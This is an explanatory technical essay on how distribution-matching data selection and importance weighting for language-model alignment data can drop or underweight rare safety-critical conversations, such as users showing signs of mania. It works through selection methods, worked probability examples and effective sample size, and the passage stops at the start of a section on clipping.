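# Distribution-matching data selection and the loss of rare safety-critical cases

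## Alignment data, selection, and rare safety-critical cases

Data selection means choosing which examples from a large collection to train a model on. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) sorts the methods by their goal. Distribution matching keeps examples that resemble the data on which the developer will test or deploy the model. Diversification removes redundancy, often by dropping very similar examples. Its most familiar form is deduplication, which removes near-copies. Both methods reduce the cost of training and can improve a model's average performance. But they may also discard the few examples of unusual situations that teach a model what to do where a mistake would cause serious harm.

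### Alignment data

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text from a vast collection of web pages, books and code. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any passage but has no consistent way of responding to requests. Developers then use alignment data to teach it how to behave. Most alignment data comes in two formats.

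A demonstration is a request with a good response, which the developer trains the model to imitate. A preference pair is a request with two responses, one of which a human annotator or another AI model has judged better. Albalak and colleagues describe the usual format as a prompt, a chosen response, and a rejected response. Some developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any response, and then train the language model toward high scores. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs. Safety examples may come in either format and differ from other examples only in subject. They might teach the model to decline a request for help with a poisoning but answer a worried parent's question about a poisonous plant.

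The Allen Institute for AI publishes its alignment data in full. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on its open models, lists 2,152,112 prompts for demonstrations and 259,922 for preference pairs for one type of model. Three named safety collections supply about 110,000 of the demonstration prompts (5%) and about 27,000 of the preference prompts (10%), so safety cases as a whole are not rare in this data. The rare ones are specific types of emergency or misuse, which may make up a small fraction of a safety collection or appear unlabeled among the 302,406 prompts that come from logs of ordinary chatbot use.

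### Why developers keep only part of it

Cost is one reason to train on only part of the available data. Another is that pools of instructions have grown large, repetitive and noisy, according to *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026). It is now common to score the examples and train only on a high-value subset. The paper argues that this choice is itself a form of alignment because it changes the weight of different behaviors in training.

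More data can also make a model worse. When the *Olmo 3* team trained on more and more preference pairs, scores on a chat benchmark and a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell, while scores on competition mathematics had not yet leveled off. The team therefore tuned the size of the dataset and worked out the mix of topics within a fixed data budget. It also filtered the pool by topic, cutting back requests for images and excess simple greetings. *DOG-DPO* (2026) went much further, using 11.6% of the available preference pairs for safety training. Its method recovered most of the safety gains and stayed competitive with training on all of the pairs.

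In its plainest form, which *Data-DPO* (2026) states, the problem is to fix a number of examples and find the subset of that size that gives the best-performing model. Distribution matching adds a target. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, set up the problem with a candidate pool $D$, the full collection from which the developer chooses; a target sample $q_1, \dots, q_M$, a small set of examples that stands in for the kind of data the subset should resemble (the target distribution); and a budget $B$, the number of examples the developer may keep. Many papers call the target sample the query set. The subset to look for is

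$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = B}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_S;\, q_j)$$

where $\theta_S$ is the model after training on subset $S$ and $\ell$ measures its error on one example. In words: of all subsets of size $B$, take the one whose model makes the smallest average error on the target sample. Solving this exactly would mean training a model on every possible subset, so practical methods score each candidate by its similarity to the target sample and choose by those scores. The average runs over the target sample and nothing else. If a situation is missing from the target sample, the model's handling of it has no direct effect on which subset wins.

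It is unclear how much developers gain from data selection methods. Nayak and colleagues tested budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples and found that random subsets often matched or beat popular methods, especially as the budget grew.

### Frequency and severity

A rare safety-critical case is an uncommon situation in which a wrong response does serious harm. Rarity and severity of harm vary independently. A request for a sonnet about a tax return is rare but harmless, while questions about painkiller doses are common and a wrong answer can kill. Much of a dataset's tail, meaning the many kinds of case that each make up a very small share of it, is harmless. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) places minority dialects, local statutes, rare diseases and old crafts in the tail of what models know, and only some of these are relevant to anyone's safety.

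Safety rules elsewhere keep the two properties apart as well. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. Its definition of a "serious incident" also offers a usable threshold for severity: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Car makers work with a standard, ISO 26262, that rates a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often a vehicle meets it, and whether a typical driver could prevent the injury. Something similar works for a language model:

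*expected harm = frequency × chance of failure × severity*

Suppose one conversation in 10 asks for help with a recipe, the model gets 2% of these wrong, and each wrong answer causes one unit of harm, such as a spoiled dinner. Suppose also that the user shows signs of a psychiatric emergency in one conversation in 10,000, the model mishandles 20% of these, and each failure causes 1,000 units of harm. Over a million conversations, recipe errors cause 100,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 2,000 units of harm, and mishandled emergencies cause 100 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20,000 units. The emergencies cause ten times as much harm even though they are a thousandth as common.

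These figures are invented, and nobody has a trustworthy scale for comparing spoiled dinners with psychiatric crises. Still, if the model had failed at the same 2% rate in both situations, the two totals would have been equal, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from the difference in failure rates. The failure rate is also the factor that training data can most directly change.

The frequency in the example is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of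 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be over half a million people based on the figure of more than 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers significantly.

Engineers of self-driving cars faced the same problem earlier. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, observe that most driving data contains little information about the events that matter for safety, so developers need steeply more data as those events become rarer. They add that the data should include near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show the car avoiding the crash. The useful examples in alignment data often resemble near misses, in that they pair a dangerous situation with a response that handles it well.

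### Outliers, label noise and difficult examples

A user asks for help with a resignation letter. Partway through, she mentions that she stopped taking her lithium last week, has hardly slept since, has never felt so clear-headed, and is about to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. Lithium is a treatment for bipolar disorder, and the other details suggest the start of a manic episode. A model that has only learned to help with letters will write a good letter without addressing these signs. A better response raises the medication and lost sleep first, and urges her to speak to her doctor before she resigns. This rare safety-critical case is hard to spot. OpenAI has written that signals of risk can be scattered across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

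An outlier is an example far from most others in the features the developer uses to compare them. A request for a knitting pattern in Esperanto verse is probably an outlier, but very little depends on the reply. An outlier may be a valid rare case or an error, and distance alone is not enough to tell which. Rare safety-critical cases are also not always outliers. The resignation conversation may well be close in vocabulary to thousands of other requests for letters.

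Label noise refers to examples whose recorded answer or preference is wrong. For example, a user might ask whether he can pour vinegar over bleach to clear a drain. One response warns that the mixture gives off chlorine gas, the other recommends it, and a hurried annotator marks the second as better. The question is ordinary and easy to answer, but the label is wrong, and a model that learns from it learns dangerous advice. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) defines cleaning as finding such pairs and either removing them or correcting their labels.

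Developers have good reason to clean preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise rates of 3.58% for HelpSteer, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP, all public datasets. These estimates probably include some honest disagreement. The SHP figure in particular is hard to read as an error rate, since labels that were wrong half the time would carry no information. Judgments of harm are also unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to mental-health conversations for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time. When labels are this uncertain, a filter designed to remove errors can easily misclassify a valid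 rare case as an error.

A merely difficult example is labeled correctly, but the model struggles to learn from it. For example, a user might ask how two overlapping tax treaties treat her pension, and an expert might correctly choose the better of two long responses that differ in a single clause. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) identified difficult preference examples by models' high validation error on them, and found that they significantly hindered alignment. Among models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the larger ones benefited from a higher proportion of difficult examples. Difficulty therefore depends on which model is learning, and a developer may be right to drop an example that is too hard for a small model. But the woman with the resignation letter is in the same danger whichever model she is talking to, and the right response to her may not be hard to learn.

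### A pool of 100,000 conversations

Suppose a developer has 100,000 alignment conversations and can select 10,000 of them. In 100 of the 100,000 (0.1%), a user with signs of mania asks for help with something ordinary, such as writing a resignation letter, and most of the recorded responses are good.

As a baseline, suppose the developer selected conversations at random. Each would have a one-in-ten chance of staying, so the developer would expect to keep about 10 of the 100 rare cases. The chance of keeping three or fewer would be less than 1%, and the chance of keeping none would be about 1 in 38,000. The drop from 100 to about 10 comes from the budget, whatever the selection method, and the rare cases would still make up roughly 0.1% of the data. At a budget of 500, the smallest that Nayak and colleagues tried, a random draw would miss all 100 about 60% of the time.

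The claim that distribution matching and deduplication endanger safety is a claim about losses beyond this baseline. It rests on four premises:

1. Selection removes rare cases at a higher rate than common ones.
2. What it removes includes valid examples, not only errors.
3. A model that trains without those examples handles such cases worse.
4. Ordinary evaluation does not reveal the loss.

If all four premises hold, a developer can release a model that scores as well as before or better but fails more often where failure does the most harm. The argument needs all four. If selection keeps 10 or more of the 100 conversations, the developer has lost nothing relative to a random draw. If the conversations it drops all have bad recorded responses, it has cleaned the data. The model might also learn the right behavior from other conversations about distress, in which case losing these matters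 little. If routine tests catch the failure, the developer can repair it before release. Each premise is open to challenge, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

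## Selecting data to resemble a target

The first premise is that selection removes rare cases at a higher rate than common ones. Whether it does depends on how a method measures resemblance to the target and how it uses those measurements to choose a subset.

### The importance weight

A selection method first reduces each example $x$ to a list of numbers $z$, its features. These may be counts of words or the output of a neural network. The example's importance weight is

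$$w(z) = \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

where $p(z)$ is how probable those features are under the target distribution and $q(z)$ is how probable they are in the candidate pool. If letters make up 4% of the target and 2% of the pool, a letter has a weight of 2. If jokes make up 1% of the target and 5% of the pool, a joke has a weight of 0.2. The average weight across the pool is 1. A developer who draws examples with probability proportional to their weight gets a subset with roughly the target's proportions, provided the pool is large enough. (A developer can also keep every example and apply the weight to the training loss instead.)

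Rarity alone does not lower the weight. A case that makes up 0.1% of both the pool and the target has a weight of 1, the same as the average example. If it makes up 0.1% of the pool but 1% of the target, its weight is 10. The weight falls below 1 only when a case is rarer in the target than in the pool, or when a poor estimate makes it seem rarer.

### Classifier filters

The developers of some early large language models used a rougher method. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, describe the filter behind GPT-3 and PaLM, models that OpenAI and Google pretrained largely on web text. The developers trained a classifier to tell formal text, such as Wikipedia articles and books, from ordinary web pages. For each page $x$ it outputs $f(x)$, the estimated probability that the page came from the formal text. The filter keeps the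 page if

$$f(x) > 1 - \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a new random number for each page. It comes from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and occasionally a large one. With the usual shape parameter of 9 and noise that starts at zero, a page passes with probability $(2 - f(x))^{-9}$. That is 42% for a page that scores 0.9, 2.6% for one that scores 0.5, and 0.3% for one that scores 0.1. If 100 pages on some unusual subject all scored 0.1, the filter would probably reject every one of them.

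The noise is meant to add variety, since the text most typical of the target scores highest. Xie and colleagues object that it is unclear how much noise to add, and that the filter does not guarantee the selected text is distributed like the target. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of target and pool examples, $f(x)/(1-f(x))$ can also serve as an estimate of the importance weight $p/q$.

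### Resampling by word counts

Xie and colleagues proposed a replacement, Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR), which estimates the weights directly. It has four steps:

1. List every word and every pair of neighboring words in each text. "Alice is eating" gives five entries: three words and two pairs. A hash function, which assigns entries to buckets in a fixed but arbitrary way, puts each one into one of 10,000 buckets. The features $z$ are the 10,000 bucket counts.
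2. Fit two bag-of-words models, one to the target sample and one to the pool. Each model is a list of 10,000 probabilities, $\gamma_p$ or $\gamma_q$, that records what share of all entries falls into each bucket. It ignores word order beyond the pairs.
3. Compute each text's weight. Both models treat entries as independent, so the weight is a product of ratios:

$$w(z) = \prod_{j=1}^{10{,}000} \left(\frac{\gamma_p[j]}{\gamma_q[j]}\right)^{z[j]}$$

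4. Draw the required number of texts without replacement, with probability proportional to weight.

The evidence for DSIR comes from pretraining text. In the main experiment, the researchers selected 25 million passages for each of eight tasks, used them to continue pretraining RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and then trained the model on the task. The average F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct, was 83.76 with DSIR, 83.46 with hand-curated collections, and 82.58 with random selection.

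Choosing the wrong target lowered performance more than choosing the right one raised it. When the researchers gave each task the worst of the datasets they had selected for the other tasks, F1 fell by 6% on average, and by 30% on a test of recognizing extremely partisan news. Because they deliberately mismatched entire tasks, these figures do not measure what happens to a rare case within a broadly suitable target, but they show that a model can do much worse on material its target sample did not represent. The breadth of the target also mattered. Text selected to match computer science papers came from the most varied sources and transferred best to other subjects, while text selected to match reviews transferred poorly.

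The evidence on whether better features help is mixed. When Xie and colleagues replaced word counts with the output of a neural network, the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks fell from 82.30 to 81.40. Gu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance*, also found that word counts did better, on five of six tasks, but their comparison is weak because they replaced only 47,000 of 1.7 million selected texts, so the two training sets were about 97% the same. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Target-Aware Language Modeling via Granular Data Sampling*, kept the counts but added word fragments and longer phrases. With ordinary word counts, selecting for a single task made the model worse at others, and the finer features reduced this side effect. They suspect the improvement comes from fewer hash collisions, in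 which unrelated words share a bucket.

### Gradients and embeddings

Most later methods look for a subset close to the target sample under some distance measure, as Nayak and colleagues show in the study from the previous section. They differ in the features they use to measure distance and in the algorithm that then picks examples.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. If a candidate and a target example call for similar changes, training on the candidate should also reduce the model's error on the target example. LESS first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool and saves a copy after each of $N = 4$ passes through that data. It then scores candidate $z$ against target example $z'$ (here the letters stand for whole examples):

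$$\mathrm{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i),\ \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th saved copy, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during that pass, $\nabla\ell$ is the target example's gradient, and $\Gamma$ is the change Adam, a standard training algorithm, would make in response to the candidate. The cosine compares only the directions of the two vectors, because when their sizes counted, the method favored short responses, which tend to have larger gradients. In tests on a pool of about 270,000 demonstrations, training on the 5% that LESS selected often gave better results than training on all of them.

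*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RDS+, a method that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text. RDS+ averages the language model's internal states across tokens (words or pieces of words), giving later tokens more weight. It then compares candidates with target examples by cosine similarity. The researchers selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tasks. RDS+ had an average score of 46.4, compared with 44.2 for LESS, 40.9 for random selection, and 42.2 for random selection balanced across data sources. When RDS+ selected from the full pool of 5.8 million examples, its average rose to 50.5. Three methods that ignored the target and ranked examples by the model's prediction error all did worse than random selection.

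Resemblance may be the wrong thing to measure. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) pretrained small language models on web text selected for four tasks, and neither the classifier filter nor DSIR consistently beat random selection. Their method, DsDM, estimates how including each candidate would change the model's error on each target example, averages these estimates over the target sample, and keeps the candidates with the largest expected reduction in error. DsDM beat random selection on all four tasks, although some of the text it selected looked like nonsense. A method like this could in principle find examples that teach a model to handle a psychiatric emergency without mentioning one. But averaging gives little weight to rare cases. If a candidate greatly helps with one target example out of 500 and has no effect on the other 499, its score is only 1/500 of that benefit.

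### From similarities to a subset

Once a developer has computed the similarity between every candidate and every target example, the simplest selection algorithm is top-k selection, which gives each candidate one score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until the budget runs out. The score may be the candidate's similarity to the target example it matches best. Selecting by this score doesn't ensure that every target example is represented. If one common type of request has thousands of very close matches in the pool, these can fill the whole budget.

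LESS uses a variant of top-k selection. It averages the gradients of the target examples within each subtask, scores every candidate against its best-matching subtask, and keeps the top 5%. The scores therefore depend on how the developer divides the target sample into subtasks. A single conversation with a manic user, grouped with 49 requests for writing help, contributes 1/50 of that subtask's average and has little influence on the scores. If the developer makes it a subtask of its own, candidates that resemble it can score as high as any others.

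Greedy round-robin, the algorithm that Ivison and colleagues use with RDS+, cycles through the target examples, adding the most similar unselected candidate for each, until the subset is full. With 500 target examples and a budget of 10,000, each target example accounts for 20 selections, however unusual it is. Rare target examples therefore don't lose selections to common ones, but the 20 candidates nearest to a rare example may still be ordinary requests that only look similar.

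Optimal transport treats the target sample as a quantity of mass, with an equal share at each target example, and finds the cheapest way to move that mass onto the candidates. Moving mass further costs more. The standard version also fixes how much each candidate must receive. Nayak and colleagues propose an unbalanced version that penalizes departures from these amounts instead:

$$\min_{\pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\pi_{ij} - \varepsilon H(\pi) + \tau_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{target}} \,\|\, \mu) + \tau_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pool}} \,\|\, \nu)$$

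In this formula, $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from target example $i$ to candidate $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The entropy term $H$ spreads the mass out. The two KL terms measure how much the totals leaving the target examples ($\pi_{\text{target}}$) and the totals reaching the candidates ($\pi_{\text{pool}}$) differ from the prescribed amounts $\mu$ and $\nu$. The method then keeps the candidates that receive the most mass.

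Relaxing the totals lets the method ignore outliers, and the two penalties determine which ones. Nayak and colleagues set $\tau_2$ to 0.0001, so a candidate far from every target example may receive almost no mass. They set $\tau_1$ to infinity, so every target example, even an unusual one, must send out its full share. Lowering $\tau_1$ would let the method ignore unusual target examples too. Even with $\tau_1$ at infinity, a rare target example's share may be spread over so many candidates that none receives enough to be selected.

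### A controlled comparison

Earlier papers had changed the features, algorithm, pool and budget all at once, so it was hard to tell which was responsible for a result. Nayak and colleagues therefore varied one part at a time. They selected subsets from a main pool of about 198,000 demonstrations and trained Llama 2 7B on each. The five target tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, school mathematics, question answering in nine languages, and exam questions across many subjects. The target samples were small, ranging from 8 examples for mathematics to 81 for the puzzles.

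The first experiment tested whether distance from the target sample predicts a model's error on it. For each type of feature, the researchers sorted the pool into ten bands from nearest to farthest, trained a model on 500 examples from each band, and measured its error on the target sample. With LESS gradients, the error rose steadily with distance on all five tasks. With RDS+ and with a standard text-embedding model, the relationship was weak or inconsistent, and in some cases the farthest band gave the lowest error.

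Lower error did not always mean better answers, however. In the nearest band, the text-embedding model led to higher task scores than LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher error on the target sample. This matters for safety because all of these methods select data to reduce error or distance, while a developer cares about how the model behaves.

The researchers then compared budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, using the round-robin algorithm each time. LESS had the lowest error on the target sample at every budget and the best scores on three tasks. RDS+ scored best on mathematics. Random selection usually did worse at small budgets but caught up as budgets grew, and on programming it was competitive with RDS+ at the larger budgets.

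In a further comparison, the researchers kept the LESS features and varied the selection algorithm. Round-robin worked best at small budgets, while unbalanced transport and a related nearest-neighbor method did better at large ones. Top-k selection by best match did worst on three of the five tasks. The researchers suggest that it may have picked examples close to only some of the target examples. Such a selection could leave a rare target example with few or no close matches.

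Some of these rankings depended on the pool. When the researchers switched to 200,000 demonstrations from the data behind *Olmo 3*, LESS still predicted error on the target sample, but RDS+ and the text-embedding model matched or beat it on puzzles, programming and mathematics. No selection algorithm was consistently best, and random selection was again competitive at larger budgets.

The study also gives a theoretical reason to minimize distance. Under certain assumptions, a model's average error on test data is at most

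$$W_1(S, Q) + W_1(Q, T) + \text{training error} + \text{other terms}$$

where $W_1$ is the transport distance between two datasets, $S$ is the selected subset, $Q$ the target sample and $T$ the test data. Selection can reduce the first term. It cannot reduce the second, which measures how badly the target sample represents the test.

This bound does little to rule out failures on rare cases. Suppose the largest possible distance between two examples is 1, and the target sample lacks a type of conversation that makes up 0.1% of the test data but otherwise matches that data. The omission adds at most 0.001 to the second term, so the bound on average error barely changes even if the model fails on every such conversation.

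A second theorem explains why random selection catches up. The largest possible advantage of the closest subset over a random one shrinks as the budget grows, down to a limit that depends on how much the pool differs from the target sample. The proof assumes a simple, bowl-shaped training problem, which large language models do not have, but the experiments show the same trend.

Nayak and colleagues compared the selected subsets by length and overlap, but did not check which kinds of cases each method left out. None of their five tasks tests safety. Their results cast doubt on whether matching helps much at large budgets, but neither support nor refute the claim that it removes rare cases.

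### How a rare case drops out

In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 conversations in the pool involve a user with signs of mania, and the developer can keep 10,000. Suppose the developer uses 500 recent user conversations as the target sample, and that such users are as rare in recent conversations as in the pool. The chance that the sample contains none of them is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. With the sample sizes in Nayak and colleagues' study, it would be 92% for 81 examples and 99% for 8. The developer would need about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one such user.

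A case missing from the target sample can still be selected. DSIR weights a conversation by its words, and a manic user's request for a resignation letter shares most of its words with other requests for letters. But unusual words can sharply lower its weight. In a version of DSIR that counts single tokens, Xie and colleagues found that some tokens never appeared in the target data. Any text containing one would have had a weight of zero, so they gave every token a tiny minimum probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their setting gives a missing token a probability of 2 in 10 billion. If "lithium" were missing from the target data and made up one in a million tokens in the pool, a single mention would cut a conversation's weight by a factor of 5,000.

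A smaller penalty is enough to do harm. Because the weight is a product, three words that are each 40% less common in the target than in the pool reduce it to about a fifth. If all 100 rare conversations have a fifth of the average weight, each has about a 2% chance of selection instead of 10%. On average, about 2 would survive resampling, and the chance of losing all of them would be about 13%, compared with about 1 in 38,000 under random selection.

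A rare case can also be present in the target sample but have features that do not capture what makes it dangerous. Suppose the user's remarks about lithium and sleep take up 30 tokens, centered on the 200th token of a 600-token conversation. RDS+ gives them about 3% of the total weight. The internal states at later tokens carry some trace of earlier ones, so the signal may be stronger than that, but the nearest candidates could still be ordinary resignation letters. Truncation can also hide a case. Nayak and colleagues cut every text off at 2,048 tokens in their main experiments, so a warning sign after that point would not have affected the conversation's features.

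When the features don't capture what makes a conversation dangerous, the method selects it at the same rate as any other request for a letter, whether that rate is high or low. Adding similar conversations to the target sample then only brings in more letter requests in general.

Gradients may do better here because they depend on the response. A good response to the manic user talks about medication and sleep before it gets to the letter, so training on it should change the model differently from training on an ordinary letter. But gradients can be insensitive to the target too. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) studied long solutions to mathematics problems and found that candidate rankings stayed very similar whichever target they supplied. The 50 strongest directions of variation accounted for 87–89% of the variation in the candidates' gradients. The target, one of five, could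 be identified 56% of the time from rankings based on those 50 directions alone, and 71% of the time from rankings based on what remained after removing them.

The five targets were unusually hard to tell apart because they were all mathematical, so the result is only weak evidence about psychiatric emergencies. The method that Lee and colleagues built on this finding also begins by shortlisting candidates by problem statement alone. Shortlisting alignment data in a similar way would ignore the response and might discard the manic user's conversation before anyone computed its gradient.

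Finally, the cut-off can exclude a rare case even when the target sample includes it and the features capture it. Suppose top-k selection keeps the best 10,000 candidates, the last of which scores 0.70. If the rare conversations all score between 0.40 and 0.65 because no two emergencies look much alike, none of them are kept. Resampling would still give each one some chance of selection, and round-robin would select the nearest ones whatever their score.

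### When matching keeps the tail

Matching can preserve rare cases, or even increase their share, if the target sample contains them. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. The pool of flips is 90% heads and 10% tails, and the target is a fair coin. Each head has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each tail has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. When they resampled 10 flips from a pool of 500, half of the selected flips were tails on average. Top-k selection by weight kept only tails.

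The same arithmetic applies to the 100 rare conversations. The table assumes that the features identify these conversations perfectly and that the weights exactly reflect a target sample of 500.

| Rare conversations in the target sample | Importance weight | Expected number kept by resampling | Number kept by round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 34 | 40 |
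| 5 | 10 | 65 | 100 |
| 25 | 50 | more than 99 | 100 |

A random draw would keep about 10, so even one rare conversation in the target sample roughly doubles the number that survive. If the developer draws the target sample at the pool's rate, it has a 61% chance of containing none, a 30% chance of containing one, and a 9% chance of containing more. In this idealized case, resampling keeps about 9 of the 100 on average, almost as many as a random draw, but the number varies much more, and there is a 61% chance that all 100 are lost.

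A developer who knows about a type of emergency can therefore add examples of it to the target sample. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest using DSIR to collect more data on underrepresented groups, though they did not test this. The first premise is thus false as a general claim about matching. It is most plausible when the target sample is small and comes from ordinary traffic, and when selection uses a top-k cut-off.

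Deliberately adding examples helps only with emergencies that someone has thought of. If the developer replaces 25 of the 500 target conversations with examples of mania, the average weight of everything the other 475 represent falls by about 5%. An emergency that appears nowhere in the target sample, such as a family whose headaches are caused by carbon monoxide poisoning, gets no extra weight.

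## Weighting examples instead of dropping them

A developer who can train on the whole pool can keep every example and multiply its contribution to the training loss by a weight. All 100 conversations with manic users then stay in the data, and the weights determine how much they count.

### The weighted loss

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the pool. If the developer multiplies each example's loss $\ell(\theta; x)$ by its importance weight, the average over the pool becomes the average over the target:

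$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(\theta; x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(\theta; x)$$

The pool's probability $q(x)$ cancels, so mania conversations that make up 1% of the target count for 1% of the loss, even if they are only 0.1% of the pool.

The cancellation works only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever $p(x)$ is. If the pool contains no conversation about carbon monoxide, the left-hand sum has no such term to weight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted loss is then strictly lower than the true loss on the target, whatever the model, so the developer's estimate is too optimistic.

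Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points in four squares, where the training data covers only two. In one arrangement, the boundary the model learned from those two squares also worked for the other two. In another it did not, and weighting failed completely. To fix this, they split a small sample from the target into examples that resemble the training data and examples that do not. They use the first group to set the weights and add the second directly to the training set. This worked in both arrangements, but it requires at least one example of whatever the training data lacks.

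The same limit applies to weighting after selection. If a subset of 10,000 examples contains two of the mania conversations, giving each a weight of 5 restores their original 0.1% share, but the model still has only two such conversations to learn from. Weighting can't help if the subset contains none of them.

### Weights for frequency and weights for harm

Importance weights correct for frequency, which can reduce the influence of a critical case. Suppose the developer deliberately collected mania conversations, so that they make up 0.1% of the pool but, by OpenAI's estimate, only 0.01% of real messages. With real traffic as the target, their importance weight is 0.1. This makes 100 of these conversations count as much as 10, which cancels the deliberate oversampling.

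A severity weight $s(x)$ instead expresses how much harm a wrong response does. A developer who wants to minimize expected harm needs both factors:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \times s(x)$$

The first section gave a mishandled emergency an invented severity of 1,000, so each mania conversation has a weight of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, compared with about 1 for an ordinary conversation.

Severity weights in effect define a new target distribution. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that minimizing a loss weighted by $w(x)$ on data from a distribution $P$ is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary loss on a distribution proportional to $w(x)P(x)$. A weight of 100 therefore trains the model as if about 9% of all conversations involved signs of mania. The developer has to decide whether that exaggeration is worth its effect on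 the rest of the model's behavior.

Weighting can increase the share of safety data even when the weights aren't based on severity. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that calculates a weight for each subject. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of safety examples in a public dataset from 4.65% to 25.25% and cut mathematics from 57.77% to 12.81%. But a single weight for the whole safety category raises its common and rare cases by the same factor.

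A finer scale of harm would need a judgment about each example. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training a model to order responses by how severely they violate a guideline, and that model's scores could in principle help set the weights. But ordering violations is easier than saying that one is 1,000 times as bad as another. A large weight also magnifies mistakes, so a bad recorded response with a weight of 100 does as much damage as 100 bad responses to ordinary requests.

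### Effective sample size

Large weights also make training noisier, because more of the result depends on a few examples. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the number of examples when all weights are the same and falls toward 1 when a single weight dominates. *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on learning from small and unbalanced datasets, relates it to a correction that survey researchers use when they sample some people at higher rates than others.

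In the pool of 100,000, let the 100 mania conversations have a weight of 100 and the other 99,900 a weight of 1. The weights sum to 99,900 + 10,000 = 109,900, so the rare conversations have 9.1% of the total. The squares sum to 99,900 + 1,000,000 = 1,099,900. The effective sample size is 109,900² / 1,099,900, or about 11,000. Other weights give the following results:

| Weight of each rare conversation | Share of total weight | Effective sample size |
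|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | about 92,600 |
| 30 | 2.9% | about 55,800 |
| 100 | 9.1% | about 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | about 400 |

An effective size of 11,000 means that the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over 11,000 examples, if losses vary about equally among rare and common cases. The model still trains on all 99,900 ordinary conversations. The extra noise comes from the 100 rare ones, because their larger weights magnify the quirks of each example.

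The noise is visible in single training steps. A random batch of 128 conversations has only a 12% chance of including any of the 100 rare ones, but when it includes one, that conversation has 44% of the batch's total weight. The developer can reduce the noise by drawing rare conversations 100 times as often instead of multiplying their loss. Each batch then contains about 12 of them, but the model sees the same 100 texts repeatedly and may memorize them.

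Very large weights can also arise by accident. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models under changed conditions, explains that when a classifier estimates the weights and the pool barely overlaps with the target, the few pool examples inside the target's range get extremely high weights. The effective sample size then drops. In reinforcement learning for language models, a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports that a few responses may then dominate each update and make training volatile.

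### Clipping

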